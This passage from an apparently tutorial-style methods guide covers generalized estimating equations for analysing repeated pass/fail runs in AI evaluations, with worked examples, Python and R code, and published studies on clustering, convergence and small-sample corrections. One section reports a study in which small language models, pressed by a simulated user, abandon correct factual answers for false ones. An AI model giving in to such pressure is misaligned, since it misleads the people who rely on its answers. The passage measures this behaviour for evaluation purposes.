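The model-based standard error is also 0.20, since the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.733 = 3.2 and 0.112 × √3.2 = 0.20. Hanley and colleagues got 0.27 from the model-based formula and 0.28 from the sandwich in their household example, and they take such agreement as a sign that the assumed correlation structure is reasonable. The agreement here isn't evidence for the assumed structure, because with a single success rate and equal numbers of runs, the two formulas are algebraically identical if the correlation is the plain average over pairs.

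### Adding a second condition

Suppose model B runs four times on each of the same items and succeeds 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1 times. Its success rate is 13/20 = 0.65, which is 0.15 higher than model A's. If all 40 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25/20 + 0.2275/20) = 0.155, about the same size as the difference itself.

But both models succeed more often on the same items. The per-item differences in success rate are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which vary much less than the success rates themselves. A GEE accounts for this pattern if it puts all eight runs of an item in one cluster. The clustered variances of the two models' overall success rates are 0.040 and 0.023, and the covariance between the rates is 0.030, so the variance of the difference is 0.040 + 0.023 − 2 × 0.030 = 0.003. The standard error of the difference is 0.055.

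An evaluator can easily lose this benefit by giving each combination of item and model its own cluster label. The GEE then allows for the correlation between repeated runs but ignores the fact that both models faced the same items:

| Clusters | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Every run separate | 0.155 |
| Every combination of item and model separate | 0.251 |
| One cluster per item, containing both models' runs | 0.055 |

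Clustering by item doesn't always narrow the interval for a comparison. If model B had succeeded 0, 1, 4, 4 and 4 times, the totals would be the same, but B would do badly on the items where A does well. The standard error of the difference would be 0.385, far larger than the naive figure.

With the original results, the GEE estimate of β₁ is 0.619, with a standard error of 0.172. The odds ratio is 1.86, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 2.60 and a p-value of about 0.0003.

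That p-value is unreliable because the sandwich formula relies on having many clusters, and this example has only five, enough to illustrate the arithmetic. With few clusters, the formula tends to underestimate the variance, so small samples need bias corrections. Two items showed no difference, and the other three all favoured model B. If the models were equally good, each of those three differences would be equally likely to favour A or B, and all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time, so an exact test gives p = 0.25.

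### Why a wrong working correlation does little harm

At the true coefficients, the residuals y_i − μ_i average zero over the population of items. The estimating equation multiplies them by D_i′V_i⁻¹, which depends on the predictors and the working correlation but not on item i's outcomes, so the weighted residuals also average zero. With many independent items, the solution therefore approaches the true coefficients even if R is wrong. (The software estimates R from the outcomes, but with many items no single item has much influence on it.) A poor choice of R makes the estimates less precise, and the sandwich variance accounts for this.

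This argument holds only if the mean model is correct. If the only predictor is which of two AI models attempted the task, the regression fits a separate success rate for each without imposing a shape on the data. But if the predictor is the time a human needs for the task, the log-odds of success may not be linear in that time. Different working correlations then give different lines, none of which is the true relationship.

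The success rate must also not depend on cluster size. If it does, different working correlations lead to estimates of different averages, and more data won't remove the difference. The SWE-bench averages over tasks and over repositories differ in much the same way. Hanley and colleagues warn that GEE intervals are then less reliable than those from within-cluster resampling, which repeatedly draws one observation from each cluster and analyses each resulting sample as independent data.

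Third, Liang and Zeger require that a run's chance of being missing not depend on earlier outcomes. Evaluators can violate this without noticing, for example by rerunning only the items that failed.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 50 easy items and a 10% chance on each of 50 hard ones. On average, it passes 50 of the 100 first runs. The evaluator then reruns the 50 failures, about 45 hard items and 5 easy ones, and the model passes 9. A GEE with an independence working correlation estimates a success rate of 59/150, or about 39%, although the true average is 50%.

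An exchangeable working correlation happens to correct this. The true correlation between runs is 0.64, so each run of an item with two runs should have a weight of 1/1.64 = 0.61. The estimate is then (50 + 9 × 0.61)/(50 + 100 × 0.61) = 50%. In this example, the algorithm starts at 39% and rises to 50% as it updates the correlation. Liang and Zeger note that missingness in binary data can depend on any single previous outcome if the working correlation is the true one. With a working correlation fixed at 0.3, however, the estimate would be only 45%, so it now matters whether the working correlation is right.

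A similar problem arises when a predictor depends on earlier outcomes. Suppose each rerun comes with a hint that has no effect. The success rate is 50% without the hint and 18% with it, because most of the hinted runs are on hard items. An independence GEE would estimate this gap accurately, but the gap is not the effect of the hint. With the working correlation fixed at 0.64, the same estimating equation would give no difference. *A Note on Marginal Linear Regression with Correlated Response Data* credits Pepe and Anderson with identifying the implicit assumption behind such disagreements, which is that a run's expected outcome given its own predictors stays the same when we also know the predictors of the other runs in the cluster. If it doesn't, a working correlation other than independence can bias the coefficients.

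Evaluators can avoid these problems by fixing the number of runs in advance, using the same number for every item and condition, and assigning conditions regardless of earlier results. They still need independent clusters, and no choice of working correlation can make clusters independent.

### From odds ratios to probabilities

The odds ratios from a logistic GEE are easy to misread because the same ratio can mean a large or a small change in the success rate. A test statistic is even less informative about the size of an effect. Weng and colleagues report a χ² of 101.86 for rewriting the policy, which is very strong evidence of some effect, but when the rewrites preserved the policy's meaning, the flip rate exceeded ordinary run-to-run noise by 1.1 to 7.6 percentage points in their four main judges.

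Standardisation turns the regression into probabilities. The evaluator sets the condition to A in every row of the data, leaves the other predictors unchanged, and averages the predicted probabilities, then does the same with the condition set to B. The difference between the two averages is the standardised effect. In the five-item example, the averages are 0.50 and 0.65. Averaging changes nothing here because the condition is the only predictor, so all rows have the same predicted probability once the condition is set. With more predictors, the predictions can differ between rows, so the averaging matters.

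For example, *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studies what happens after a user talks a model out of a correct answer. A model first had to correctly answer a factual question asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then pressed it to accept a false answer for up to four turns. If the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again, either with the full history, with parts of it removed, or in a fresh conversation.

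One of their experiments covered 126 such events in five small models. Each event had five versions of the history, except for five events that had six, which gave 635 observations. They fitted a logistic GEE with the question as the cluster and an exchangeable working correlation. The predictors were the version of the history, the model and the dataset the question came from. The odds of a correct answer with the full history were 0.055 times the odds in a fresh conversation (95% interval 0.023 to 0.130).

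This ratio would take a success rate of 90% to 33%, because odds of 9 become 0.495, and a success rate of 50% to 5%. The models' overall success rate fell less than this ratio would imply, from 90.5% in fresh conversations (114 of 126) to 54.0% with the full history (68 of 126). The odds ratio calculated from these two totals is 0.12.

The two ratios differ because 0.055 compares answers within the same model and dataset, while 0.12 compares averages over all models and datasets. Suppose half of the events came from a model that is right 99% of the time in fresh conversations and half from one that is right 80% of the time. If the odds ratio is 0.055 for each model, the first falls to 84% and the second to 18%. The average then falls from 89.5% to 51%, an odds ratio of 0.12.

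The published counts for each model allow a simple standardisation. An ordinary logistic regression on the fresh and full-history answers, with the condition and the model as predictors, gives an odds ratio of about 0.08. This differs from 0.055 because the published GEE also includes the dataset and the other versions of the history. The table compares the regression's predictions with the observed rates of correct answers:

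| Model | Events | Fresh, observed | Fresh, predicted | Full history, observed | Full history, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 10 | 100% | 94% | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 31 | 94% | 98% | 87% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 23 | 91% | 99% | 91% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 75% | 88% | 50% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46 | 91% | 81% | 15% | 25% |
| All events | 126 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

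The averages in the last row are the standardised probabilities, and the effect is a fall of 36.5 percentage points. These probabilities match the observed totals because every event appears in both conditions. If one condition had more of the hard items, the standardised probabilities would correct for the imbalance, unlike the raw totals.

The table also shows that a single odds ratio fits these models badly. The regression predicts that Qwen 3.5 9B loses about 15 points with the full history, but it lost none. Llama 3.2 3B lost 76 points and accounts for 35 of the 46 extra correct answers in fresh conversations. Dutta and colleagues say that the pooled ratio doesn't describe an effect common to all the models. Their test for differences between models was not significant (p = 0.141), but with as few as 10 events for a model, this is weak evidence that the effects are equal.

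The standardised effect also depends on the mix of rows. Llama 3.2 3B supplied over a third of the events because it so often gave in to pressure. If all five models counted equally, the observed rates would be 90% and 59%, a fall of about 32 points. The request settings also mattered. When Dutta and colleagues corrected them and repeated the test, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full history, up from 7.

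A standardised difference needs its own interval. One way to get it is to resample whole items with replacement repeatedly, refitting the GEE and redoing the standardisation each time. Dutta and colleagues resampled questions this way 10,000 times for their rates and differences, but not for the odds ratio.

### Code

The following Python code builds the five-item example, fits the GEE and standardises the result. The function call follows *Generalized Estimating Equations*, a page in the documentation for the statistics library statsmodels.

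```python
import pandas as pd
import statsmodels.api as sm
import statsmodels.formula.api as smf

passes = {"A": [4, 4, 2, 0, 0], "B": [4, 4, 3, 1, 1]}
df = pd.DataFrame([
    {"item": i, "condition": c, "success": int(run < k)}
    for c, counts in passes.items()
    for i, k in enumerate(counts)
    for run in range(4)
])

model = smf.gee("success ~ condition", "item", df,
                family=sm.families.Binomial(),
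                cov_struct=sm.cov_struct.Exchangeable())
fit = model.fit()
print(fit.summary())

rate_a = fit.predict(df.assign(condition="A")).mean()
rate_b = fit.predict(df.assign(condition="B")).mean()
print(rate_a, rate_b, rate_b - rate_a)
```

The summary should show a coefficient of 0.619 for condition B with a standard error of 0.172, and the last line should print 0.50, 0.65 and 0.15, apart from rounding. By default, statsmodels reports the sandwich variance, which it labels "robust". Its "naive" option reports the model-based variance, which uses the working correlation and so doesn't necessarily treat the runs as independent. Naive standard errors can be larger than robust ones for comparisons within items, although the library's notes describe them as smaller. With an independence working correlation, the naive standard error of β₁ here would be about 0.65, almost four times the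 robust one.

The equivalent in R uses the geepack package:

```r
library(geepack)

df <- df[order(df$item), ]
fit <- geeglm(success ~ condition, id = item, data = df,
              family = binomial, corstr = "exchangeable")
summary(fit)
```

The sorting line is essential because geepack requires all rows of a cluster to be next to each other, and the Python code above lists all of model A's runs before model B's. Without sorting, geepack would treat each item's runs under A and B as separate clusters, and the standard error of the difference in success rates would be 0.251 instead of 0.055.

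## Choosing the working correlation, and what to do when the fit fails

The code above asks for an exchangeable working correlation, which is one of four common choices. For an item with four runs or attempts, the matrices are:

```
Independence         Exchangeable
1   0   0   0        1   r   r   r
0   1   0   0        r   1   r   r
0   0   1   0        r   r   1   r
0   0   0   1        r   r   r   1

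AR(1)                Unstructured
1   r   r²  r³       1   r12 r13 r14
r   1   r   r²       r12 1   r23 r24
r²  r   1   r        r13 r23 1   r34
r³  r²  r   1        r14 r24 r34 1
```

The exchangeable matrix suits fresh runs of one item. The runs have no meaningful order, so every pair should have the same correlation.

AR(1), short for first-order autoregressive, suits ordered attempts in which the agent remembers earlier ones. The correlation shrinks the further apart two attempts are, so at r = 0.6 it is 0.6 between neighbouring attempts and 0.22 between the first and the fourth. *A comparison of several approaches for choosing between working correlation structures* (Shults, Sun and colleagues, 2009) describes this pattern as plausible for measurements at roughly equal intervals. It is less plausible for long series of attempts on a single item, because AR(1) treats distant attempts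 as almost independent. Those attempts still share the item's difficulty, so their correlation should level off above zero.

The unstructured matrix gives each pair of outcomes within an item its own correlation. It suits designs with a few fixed conditions, such as three prompts each used once per item, where outcomes under two similar prompts may correlate more strongly with each other than with the outcome under the third. With m outcomes per item, there are m(m − 1)/2 correlations to estimate, which is 3 for three conditions but 28 for eight. Shults and colleagues add that this structure is straightforward only when every cluster has the same number of observations.

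Repeated runs are rarely independent. Evaluators still use an independence working correlation because it is simple, the fit seldom fails, and the sandwich variance accounts for the correlation that the working matrix leaves out.

### When the choice makes a difference

In a balanced comparison, where every item has the same number of runs in each condition and condition is the only predictor, independence and exchangeable working correlations give identical coefficients and sandwich standard errors. Every item gets the same weights under either structure, so the fitted success rates equal the observed ones. The five-item example gives an odds ratio of 1.86 under both.

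The choice of working correlation matters when items differ in their mix of conditions. Suppose 100 items get five runs each. Half the items get four runs of model A and one of model B, and the other half get the reverse. If both success rates are near 50% and any two runs of an item have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.054 with an independence working correlation and 0.034 with an exchangeable one. The independence fit compares the overall success rates, which come largely from different items, while the exchangeable fit gives more weight to comparisons within an item. An evaluator using independence would need about 2.5 times as many items for the same precision.

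### Selection criteria

Several statistics claim to pick the best structure from the data. The best known is the quasi-likelihood information criterion (QIC), where lower is better:

QIC = −2 QL + 2 trace(H_I × sandwich variance)

QL is the log-likelihood calculated as if all runs were independent, and H_I is the inverse of the variance that independent runs would give. The second term measures how far the sandwich variance exceeds the naive one. For model A alone in the five-item example, H_I is 5 and the sandwich variance is 0.64, so the trace is 3.2, which is the design effect. A variant, the correlation information criterion (CIC), uses only the trace, because the working correlation affects QL only through small changes in the coefficients, and QL mostly adds noise.

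In a balanced comparison, QIC can't distinguish independence from exchangeable, because every quantity in its formula is the same for both. When the structures do differ, QIC tends to favour the most complicated one. Inan, Latif and Preisser (2018), in *A prediction criterion for working correlation structure selection in GEE*, simulated 48 scenarios with 50 or 100 clusters of three to five outcomes. CIC picked the unstructured matrix more than 80% of the time in every scenario, whatever the true structure, and QIC picked it 40% to 65% of the time. *Correlation structure and variable selection in generalized estimating equations* (2015) explains that CIC behaves this way because it has no penalty for the number of correlations estimated, and calls its performance meaningless when the candidates differ in that number.

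The Rotnitzky–Jewell criteria instead select the structure for which the model-based and sandwich variances agree most closely. In simulations by Shults and colleagues, where the true structure was AR(1), these criteria did better than the alternative at high correlations. But no criterion is reliable in small samples. Inan and colleagues compared seven criteria. When the true structure was AR(1) with a correlation of 0.2, the best of them selected it in 36% of pass/fail data sets with 50 clusters, compared with 25% for guessing among the four candidates.

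These criteria also compare variances or residuals and don't detect whether a structure biases the coefficients. It is better to choose the structure from the design before seeing the results, and to use the criteria, if at all, to decide between structures that the design makes equally plausible.

### Limits on the correlation of pass/fail outcomes

Two pass/fail outcomes with different success rates can't have a correlation of 1, because one must sometimes be a pass when the other is a fail. The averages of two continuous measurements don't limit their correlation in this way, so it can be anything from −1 to 1.

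Let the success rates be a and b, with a the smaller. Both outcomes can succeed together at most a share a of the time, so their covariance is at most a − ab. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the largest possible correlation:

√(a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)))

| Success rates | Largest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.25 |
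| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.11 |

AI evaluations often put such different conditions in one cluster. Suppose an agent runs five times on each item without a search tool, with a 10% success rate, and five times with the tool, with a 90% success rate. Runs in the same condition might have a correlation of 0.7, but at these success rates, runs in different conditions can have a correlation of at most 0.11. Each item has 20 pairs of runs within conditions and 25 between them. Even if the between-condition correlation is at its maximum, the average over all 45 pairs is 0.37. A single shared correlation describes neither kind of pair, because 0.37 is about half the correlation within conditions and more than three times the maximum between them.

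A fit with an impossible correlation can still converge, and the sandwich variance then remains valid. But Shing, Preisser and Zink (2020) warn in *GEECORR* that violating these limits may prevent convergence. Their macro for the statistics package SAS checks the limits at every update and can reduce any correlation that violates them by 5% at a time, up to 20 times per update. This works for minor violations, but 20 reductions would lower a correlation of 0.37 only to 0.13.

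A better solution is to let the correlation vary. GEECORR fits a second regression for the correlations, so an evaluator can estimate one value for pairs in the same condition and another for pairs in different conditions. *Generalized Correlation Regression for Disentangling Dependence in Clustered Data* (Wang, Leng and Tang, 2025) also models correlations with predictors. It uses a transformed scale that always produces a positive definite matrix, which the GEE can invert. The transformation doesn't involve the success rates, so it can't by itself keep pass/fail correlations within the limits above.

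### Runs that always agree

Fits also fail when runs of the same item nearly always agree. The inverse of the exchangeable matrix multiplies differences between those runs by 1/(1 − r). That factor is 2.5 at r = 0.6 and 20 at r = 0.95. Zhou and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.95 among their 16 models. A few items with mixed results can then dominate the updates and make them unstable. If all runs of every item agree, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the matrix has no inverse.

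Shults and colleagues note that outcomes within a group are especially likely to be identical when the correlation is high and the group has few measurements. A few items with identical outcomes are harmless, and four of the five items in the worked example had identical outcomes for model A. If every item's outcomes are identical within each condition, the evaluator can keep one row per item and condition, because the repeats add no information.

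### Conditions with no failures or no successes

If a model passes every run in some condition, no finite coefficient solves the estimating equation, because the log-odds of a 100% success rate are infinite. The same happens if it fails every run, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. This problem, called separation, also occurs when a combination of predictors perfectly predicts the outcome. If the prediction is perfect for only part of the data, it is called quasi-complete separation.

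The software keeps raising the coefficient until it reaches the update limit. When it fits a single success rate and every run succeeded, each update adds slightly more than 1 to the log-odds, and they reach about 26 after 25 updates from zero. Log-odds of 10 already mean one failure in about 22,000 runs, so the final value reflects the update limit and doesn't measure the model's performance.

The sandwich standard error does not reveal this problem. As the fitted success rate approaches 100%, the residuals shrink towards zero, and the standard error of the log-odds settles near 1/√n for n items of equal size. With 25 items, the output could show log-odds of 26 with a standard error of 0.2, which looks extremely precise.

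Geroldinger, Blagus and colleagues (2022), in *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, found such output in real data on 533 dental implants in 134 patients. None of the 24 implants in patients on one type of drug had the complication under study. Four of the five GEE programs tested reported that they had not converged. The fifth, geeglm, which the R code above uses, reported no error and gave a coefficient of −39.03 with a standard error of 0.65, and so a tiny p-value.

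The standard remedy for independent data is Firth's logistic regression, which adds a small penalty to keep the coefficients finite. For a single success rate, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure. A model that passes 20 of 20 runs then has an estimated success rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%, with log-odds of 3.7.

Geroldinger and colleagues tested two ways of extending this idea to GEE. Penalised GEE, which other researchers had already proposed, changes the estimating equation. Their own method, augmented GEE, adds weighted artificial observations to the data. In the scenario with the most separation, which had 20 small clusters, high correlation and a 10% event rate, ordinary GEE failed in 72% of data sets and augmented GEE in about 25%. Only 65% of those data sets were separated, so separation isn't the only cause of failure. Penalised GEE often had a lower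 failure rate than augmented GEE, but with 100 large, strongly correlated clusters it failed more often than ordinary GEE. Geroldinger and colleagues recommend penalised GEE where software is available, and otherwise a simple version of augmented GEE that adds the artificial observations once.

Separation can also force a change of outcome variable. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had 321 high school students rate AI-written feedback on a three-point scale. They first tried an ordinal GEE, which keeps the order of the three points, but most ratings were at the top of the scale, and the resulting quasi-complete separation kept the model from converging. They then merged the two lower points and fitted a logistic GEE to "agree" versus "not agree".

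Merging the lower points of the rating scale may have hidden some differences, because it discards any distinction between a middling rating and a bad one. In an earlier analysis that treated the ratings as ordinary numbers, praise-heavy feedback scored significantly lower than standard feedback on all six criteria. In the logistic analysis it scored significantly lower only on trustworthiness, though the differences were mostly in the same direction in both analyses.

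A penalised ordinal model might have avoided this choice. *A bias-reduced generalized estimating equation approach for proportional odds models* tested one in simulations of small trials. In one scenario, ordinary ordinal GEE had convergence problems in 7% to 8% of data sets with a sample size of 20, and in less than 0.1% with 50. The bias-reduced version had none. The feedback study had far more participants, so its trouble came from the skewed ratings rather than a small sample. The simulations are therefore only indirect evidence that the method would have worked there.

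### Two evaluations that fell back on independence

Large data sets don't prevent these failures. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, fitted a logistic GEE to 87,552 pass/fail outcomes of AI-written data-analysis code. The clusters were 304 questions, each with 288 outcomes, one for each combination of six model configurations, three phrasings, two programming languages and eight prompting conditions. The exchangeable fit was numerically unstable and did not converge, so Leelar and colleagues instead reported an independence fit with standard errors clustered by question.

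They don't identify the cause. One plausible reason is that a single correlation had to describe 41,328 pairs of outcomes per question, from conditions with different success rates. An unstructured matrix would not have helped, because it requires estimating 41,328 separate correlations, and there were only 304 clusters. The fallback probably reduced precision only slightly, since every question appeared in every combination. It affected only a supplementary analysis, because the main tests compared paired outcomes directly.

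Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, had the same problem with a pre-registered analysis. The study tested how the wording of agents' responsibilities affects whether a chain of agents reports a fault. Each of two AI models had 480 blocks of 120 episodes. The planned exchangeable fit converged for neither model. Arslan therefore reported an independence fit, disclosed the change, and published the main contrast under four specifications. Two of them are mixed models, which give each block its own baseline, fitted by different approximations. The estimates are in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

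| Specification | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GEE, exchangeable (planned) | 0.22 (−3.90 to 4.34), not converged | not converged |
| GEE, independence (reported) | 1.08 (−3.05 to 5.22) | −1.29 (−4.11 to 1.52) |
| Mixed model, variational Bayes | 1.66 (−5.33 to 8.66) | −3.83 (−8.55 to 0.89) |
| Mixed model, maximum a posteriori | 0.20 (−30.98 to 31.37) | −5.69 (−26.65 to 15.27) |

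Every interval includes zero, so the fallback did not create the null result. The independence fit is the most informative, and it is evidence against contrasts larger than about five points in either direction. The first row only reports the values at which the algorithm happened to stop, and the last row's intervals are so wide that they would include zero for almost any realistic effect.

Arslan suggests that the exchangeable fit failed because blocks differed so much: their standard deviation was 4.1 to 7.8 on the log-odds scale. With a spread that large, many blocks have nearly the same outcome in every episode. The design gave every block the same number of episodes in each condition, so an independence working correlation should have lost almost no precision here either.

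### When memory depends on earlier results

If a predictor depends on earlier outcomes, there is reason to choose independence from the start, not only as a fallback. An agent's memory is such a predictor, because its contents on the second attempt depend on how the first one went.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) writes the assumption from the previous section, which Pepe and Anderson identified in 1994, as:

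E(y_ij | X_i) = E(y_ij | x_ij)

Here x_ij stands for the predictors of attempt j, and X_i for those of all attempts in the cluster, so the other attempts' predictors must add no information about the outcome of attempt j. Memory breaks this assumption because a working solution in the agent's memory at the start of attempt 2 means that attempt 1 succeeded.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) shows the resulting bias with two observations per person. Under working independence, the estimating equation multiplies each attempt's residual only by that attempt's own predictors. A nonzero working correlation adds cross-products such as x_i2(y_i1 − μ_i1). Suppose x_i2 is 1 if attempt 1 succeeded and 0 if it failed. This cross-product must average zero to avoid bias, but it averages μ_i1(1 − μ_i1), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%.

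The bias can be large. Suppose all items are equally hard, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time without a saved solution and 80% of the time with one. It saves a solution whenever attempt 1 succeeds. An independence GEE recovers 50% and 80%. Fixing the working correlation at 0.3, perhaps from a pilot study, gives 55% and 67% instead, so the apparent benefit of memory falls from 30 points to 13. Software that estimated the correlation would estimate it as zero in this simple case and avoid the error, but with real items, differences in difficulty would usually make the estimate positive.

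With an independence working correlation, the model estimates how often the agent succeeds given what its memory contains. Differences in that rate are not necessarily caused by the memory. As with the useless hint in the previous section, they could come entirely from item difficulty. Randomising whether the agent can use its notes on each attempt is a safer way to measure the memory's effect.

*Repeated Measures Regression in Laboratory, Clinical and Environmental Research* warns that, unless the working correlation is independence, including a predictor that depends on earlier outcomes can also bias the coefficients of predictors that don't. A regression on memory contents and model type could therefore misjudge the difference between models. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* also advises against working correlations other than independence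 when cluster size is related to the outcome. It gives the same advice when clusters with certain predictor values have different outcomes for other reasons, as happens if evaluators give a tool mainly to agents working on hard items.

Working independence gives less precise estimates in some designs. *Penalized KLIC Model Selection for the Generalized Method of Moments* (2026) describes this trade-off as a dilemma and uses the generalised method of moments. This method can include the cross-products that average zero and leave out the others, but the analyst has to know which ones average zero.

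### What to try, in order

1. **Check the table.** Confirm that the cluster labels and row order are right, then count successes and failures in every combination of predictors. Treat any coefficient beyond about 10 in either direction as a failed fit, even if the software reports no error.
2. **Simplify the regression.** If an empty cell comes from an interaction or predictor that the question doesn't need, remove it. Don't remove the condition under study just because it has a perfect score.
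3. **Use penalised or augmented GEE for the remaining separation.** Publish the raw counts as well, because the penalty partly determines the estimate when a model passes every run.
4. **Switch to independence if the correlation is the problem.** Keep the same clusters and the sandwich variance. In a balanced comparison of conditions, no further step is needed.
5. **Model the correlation if the design is unbalanced and precision matters.** Try separate values for pairs in the same condition and pairs in different conditions, unless a predictor depends on earlier outcomes. This can be slow, since GEECORR needs one row per pair of outcomes, or 12.6 million rows for data the size of Leelar and colleagues'.
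6. **Report the failure.** State which structure was planned and which replaced it, and don't present numbers from a fit that didn't converge as estimates. A pre-registration can name the fallback in advance, so that the results can't influence the choice.

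## Getting a valid interval from few clusters

A GEE can converge without warnings and still give an interval that is too narrow, because the sandwich variance relies on having many clusters. Agent evaluations often have few clusters, since realistic tasks take a lot of work to write.

Hua and Lian (2026) faced this problem in *WorkWorlds*. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from the de-identified records of a real one and tested whether agents do better when an expert chooses the files for a task. In one condition, the agent could open every file that an employee in the relevant job could see (775 for some jobs). In the other, it could open only the files that one of two experts had picked, typically about nine.

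The eight tasks included auditing a change of supplier. Three agents each attempted every task eight times, four times with all the files and twice with each expert's selection, which made 192 runs. Each task had its own list of criteria, 72 across all tasks, so the runs produced 1,728 pass/fail scores.

Hua and Lian fitted a logistic GEE with condition and agent as predictors, an exchangeable working correlation, and the task as the cluster. The standardised pass rate was 68.0% with all the files and 76.7% with the experts' selections, a difference of 8.7 percentage points. They resampled whole tasks 10,000 times to get a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points, and called the difference statistically significant. When they left out one task at a time, the difference ranged from 6.4 to 11.8 points. They warned that, with only eight tasks, the interval's coverage (the share of repeated studies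 in which it would contain the true value) might not be 95%.

### Why the sandwich variance is too small

The sandwich variance uses residuals, which measure how far the outcomes are from the fitted success rates rather than from the true ones. Fitting pulls the estimated rates towards the data, so residuals are smaller than true errors on average.

Suppose we measure one difference between conditions for each of eight tasks and average them. The eight differences lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the sandwich variance, which is based on their squared deviations, is on average 7/8 as large as it should be. The bias is worse if each condition has its own clusters. With three clusters per condition, the estimated variance is on average 2/3 of the true value.

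The variance estimate is also noisy. Even without the bias, a variance estimated from eight normally distributed differences falls below half its true value about one time in six, which makes the interval far too narrow. The normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this noise.

If the differences are normally distributed and every cluster appears in both conditions, we can calculate the combined effect exactly:

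| Clusters | Real coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |

The same calculation for six clusters, three in each condition, gives a false-positive rate of 18.5%. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, found the same rate when they simulated uncorrected GEEs with six clusters. When they reanalysed a blood transfusion trial with 936 patients in six clusters, the p-value was 0.01 from an uncorrected GEE and 0.15 from a corrected one.

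### Correcting the standard error

Two common corrections, both published in 2001, enlarge the residuals before they enter the sandwich formula. Both corrections use each cluster's leverage, which measures how strongly the cluster's outcomes affect its own fitted success rates. In the notation of the estimating equation, the leverage of item i is the matrix L_i = D_i H⁻¹ D_i′ V_i⁻¹.

- The Kauermann–Carroll correction multiplies the residuals of item i by (I − L_i)^(−1/2).
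- The Mancl–DeRouen correction multiplies them by (I − L_i)⁻¹.

In a balanced comparison with n items, the Kauermann–Carroll correction multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1), which exactly cancels the bias described above. Mancl–DeRouen multiplies it by the square of that factor, which makes it too large on average. Afiaz and Rahman (2026) explain in *Overstuffed sandwiches and separation anxiety* that this happens because the full inverse undoes the shrinkage a cluster causes in its own residuals but leaves in a contribution from the other clusters' errors.

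Neither correction deals with the noise in the variance estimate. For that, analysts replace the normal distribution with a t distribution, which has heavier tails. Its degrees of freedom are usually the number of clusters minus the number of coefficients. In the earlier five-item comparison of models A and B, the log-odds differed by 0.619, and there are three degrees of freedom:

| Standard error | Value | Reference distribution | p-value |
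|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 0.172 | normal | 0.0003 |
| Sandwich | 0.172 | t | 0.037 |
| Kauermann–Carroll | 0.192 | t | 0.048 |
| Mancl–DeRouen | 0.215 | t | 0.063 |

Most of the change comes from replacing 1.96 with a critical value from the t distribution, so correcting only the standard error leaves the larger problem in place.

Simulations broadly agree with this theory. Afiaz and Rahman tested penalised GEE on pass/fail data in which the treatment had no effect, using t distributions throughout. A valid 5% test should give 5% false positives:

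| Standard error | 10 clusters | 30 clusters | 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 10.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Kauermann–Carroll | 7.3% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Mancl–DeRouen | 4.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. With ten clusters and a 10% event rate, the three rates were 14.6%, 10.2% and 6.3%. The choice of correction can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Afiaz and Rahman picked a sample of ten patients to illustrate this, in which 13 published variance estimators gave p-values from 0.014 to 0.310 for the same coefficient.

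*Getting it right* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2025) prefers the Kauermann–Carroll correction for most trials in which each cluster gets one condition, because Mancl–DeRouen can be too cautious and lose power. For rare outcomes with higher correlations, it recommends the more cautious corrections.

AI evaluations usually put every item in every condition. The closest medical equivalent is the stepped wedge trial, in which each cluster starts in the control condition and later switches to the treatment. In *Comparison of small-sample standard-error corrections for generalised estimating equations*, Thompson, Hemming and colleagues (2020) simulated such trials with pass/fail outcomes. With 12 clusters, uncorrected standard errors were 14% too small on average. The Kauermann–Carroll correction removed this bias when the working correlation was independence. With an exchangeable working correlation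 and 300 observations per cluster, however, the correction's matrix inversion became unstable, and standard errors were 91% too large on average when the true correlation was also exchangeable. Evaluations with hundreds of outcomes per task, such as WorkWorlds with an average of 216, could have the same problem.

### Resampling whole tasks

Hua and Lian used a cluster bootstrap instead of a corrected sandwich estimator. They refitted the GEE to each resampled set of tasks and took the middle 95% of the resulting differences as the interval.

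This respects the correlation within tasks but doesn't solve the problem of few clusters. Resampled averages vary around the observed average, so their variance has the same 7/8 bias as the sandwich. The percentile interval also makes no allowance for noise in the variance. The published results for each task let a reader check how much this matters:

| Task | Experts' files minus all files, percentage points |
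|---|---|
| Supplier-change audit | +27.1 |
| Records integrity | +17.6 |
| Authority response | +11.3 |
| Stability update | +9.8 |
| Qualification sweep | +6.7 |
| Overwrap position | +4.5 |
| Shelf-life assessment | +3.3 |
| Validation defense | −13.0 |

The average is 8.4 points and the standard deviation is 11.6, so the standard error is 11.6/√8 = 4.1. With seven degrees of freedom the t multiplier is 2.36, and the interval is −1.3 to 18.1 (p = 0.08). If we instead shrink the standard error by √(7/8) and use 1.96, we get 0.9 to 16.0, which is almost the published interval. The published interval excludes zero because of these two shortcuts.

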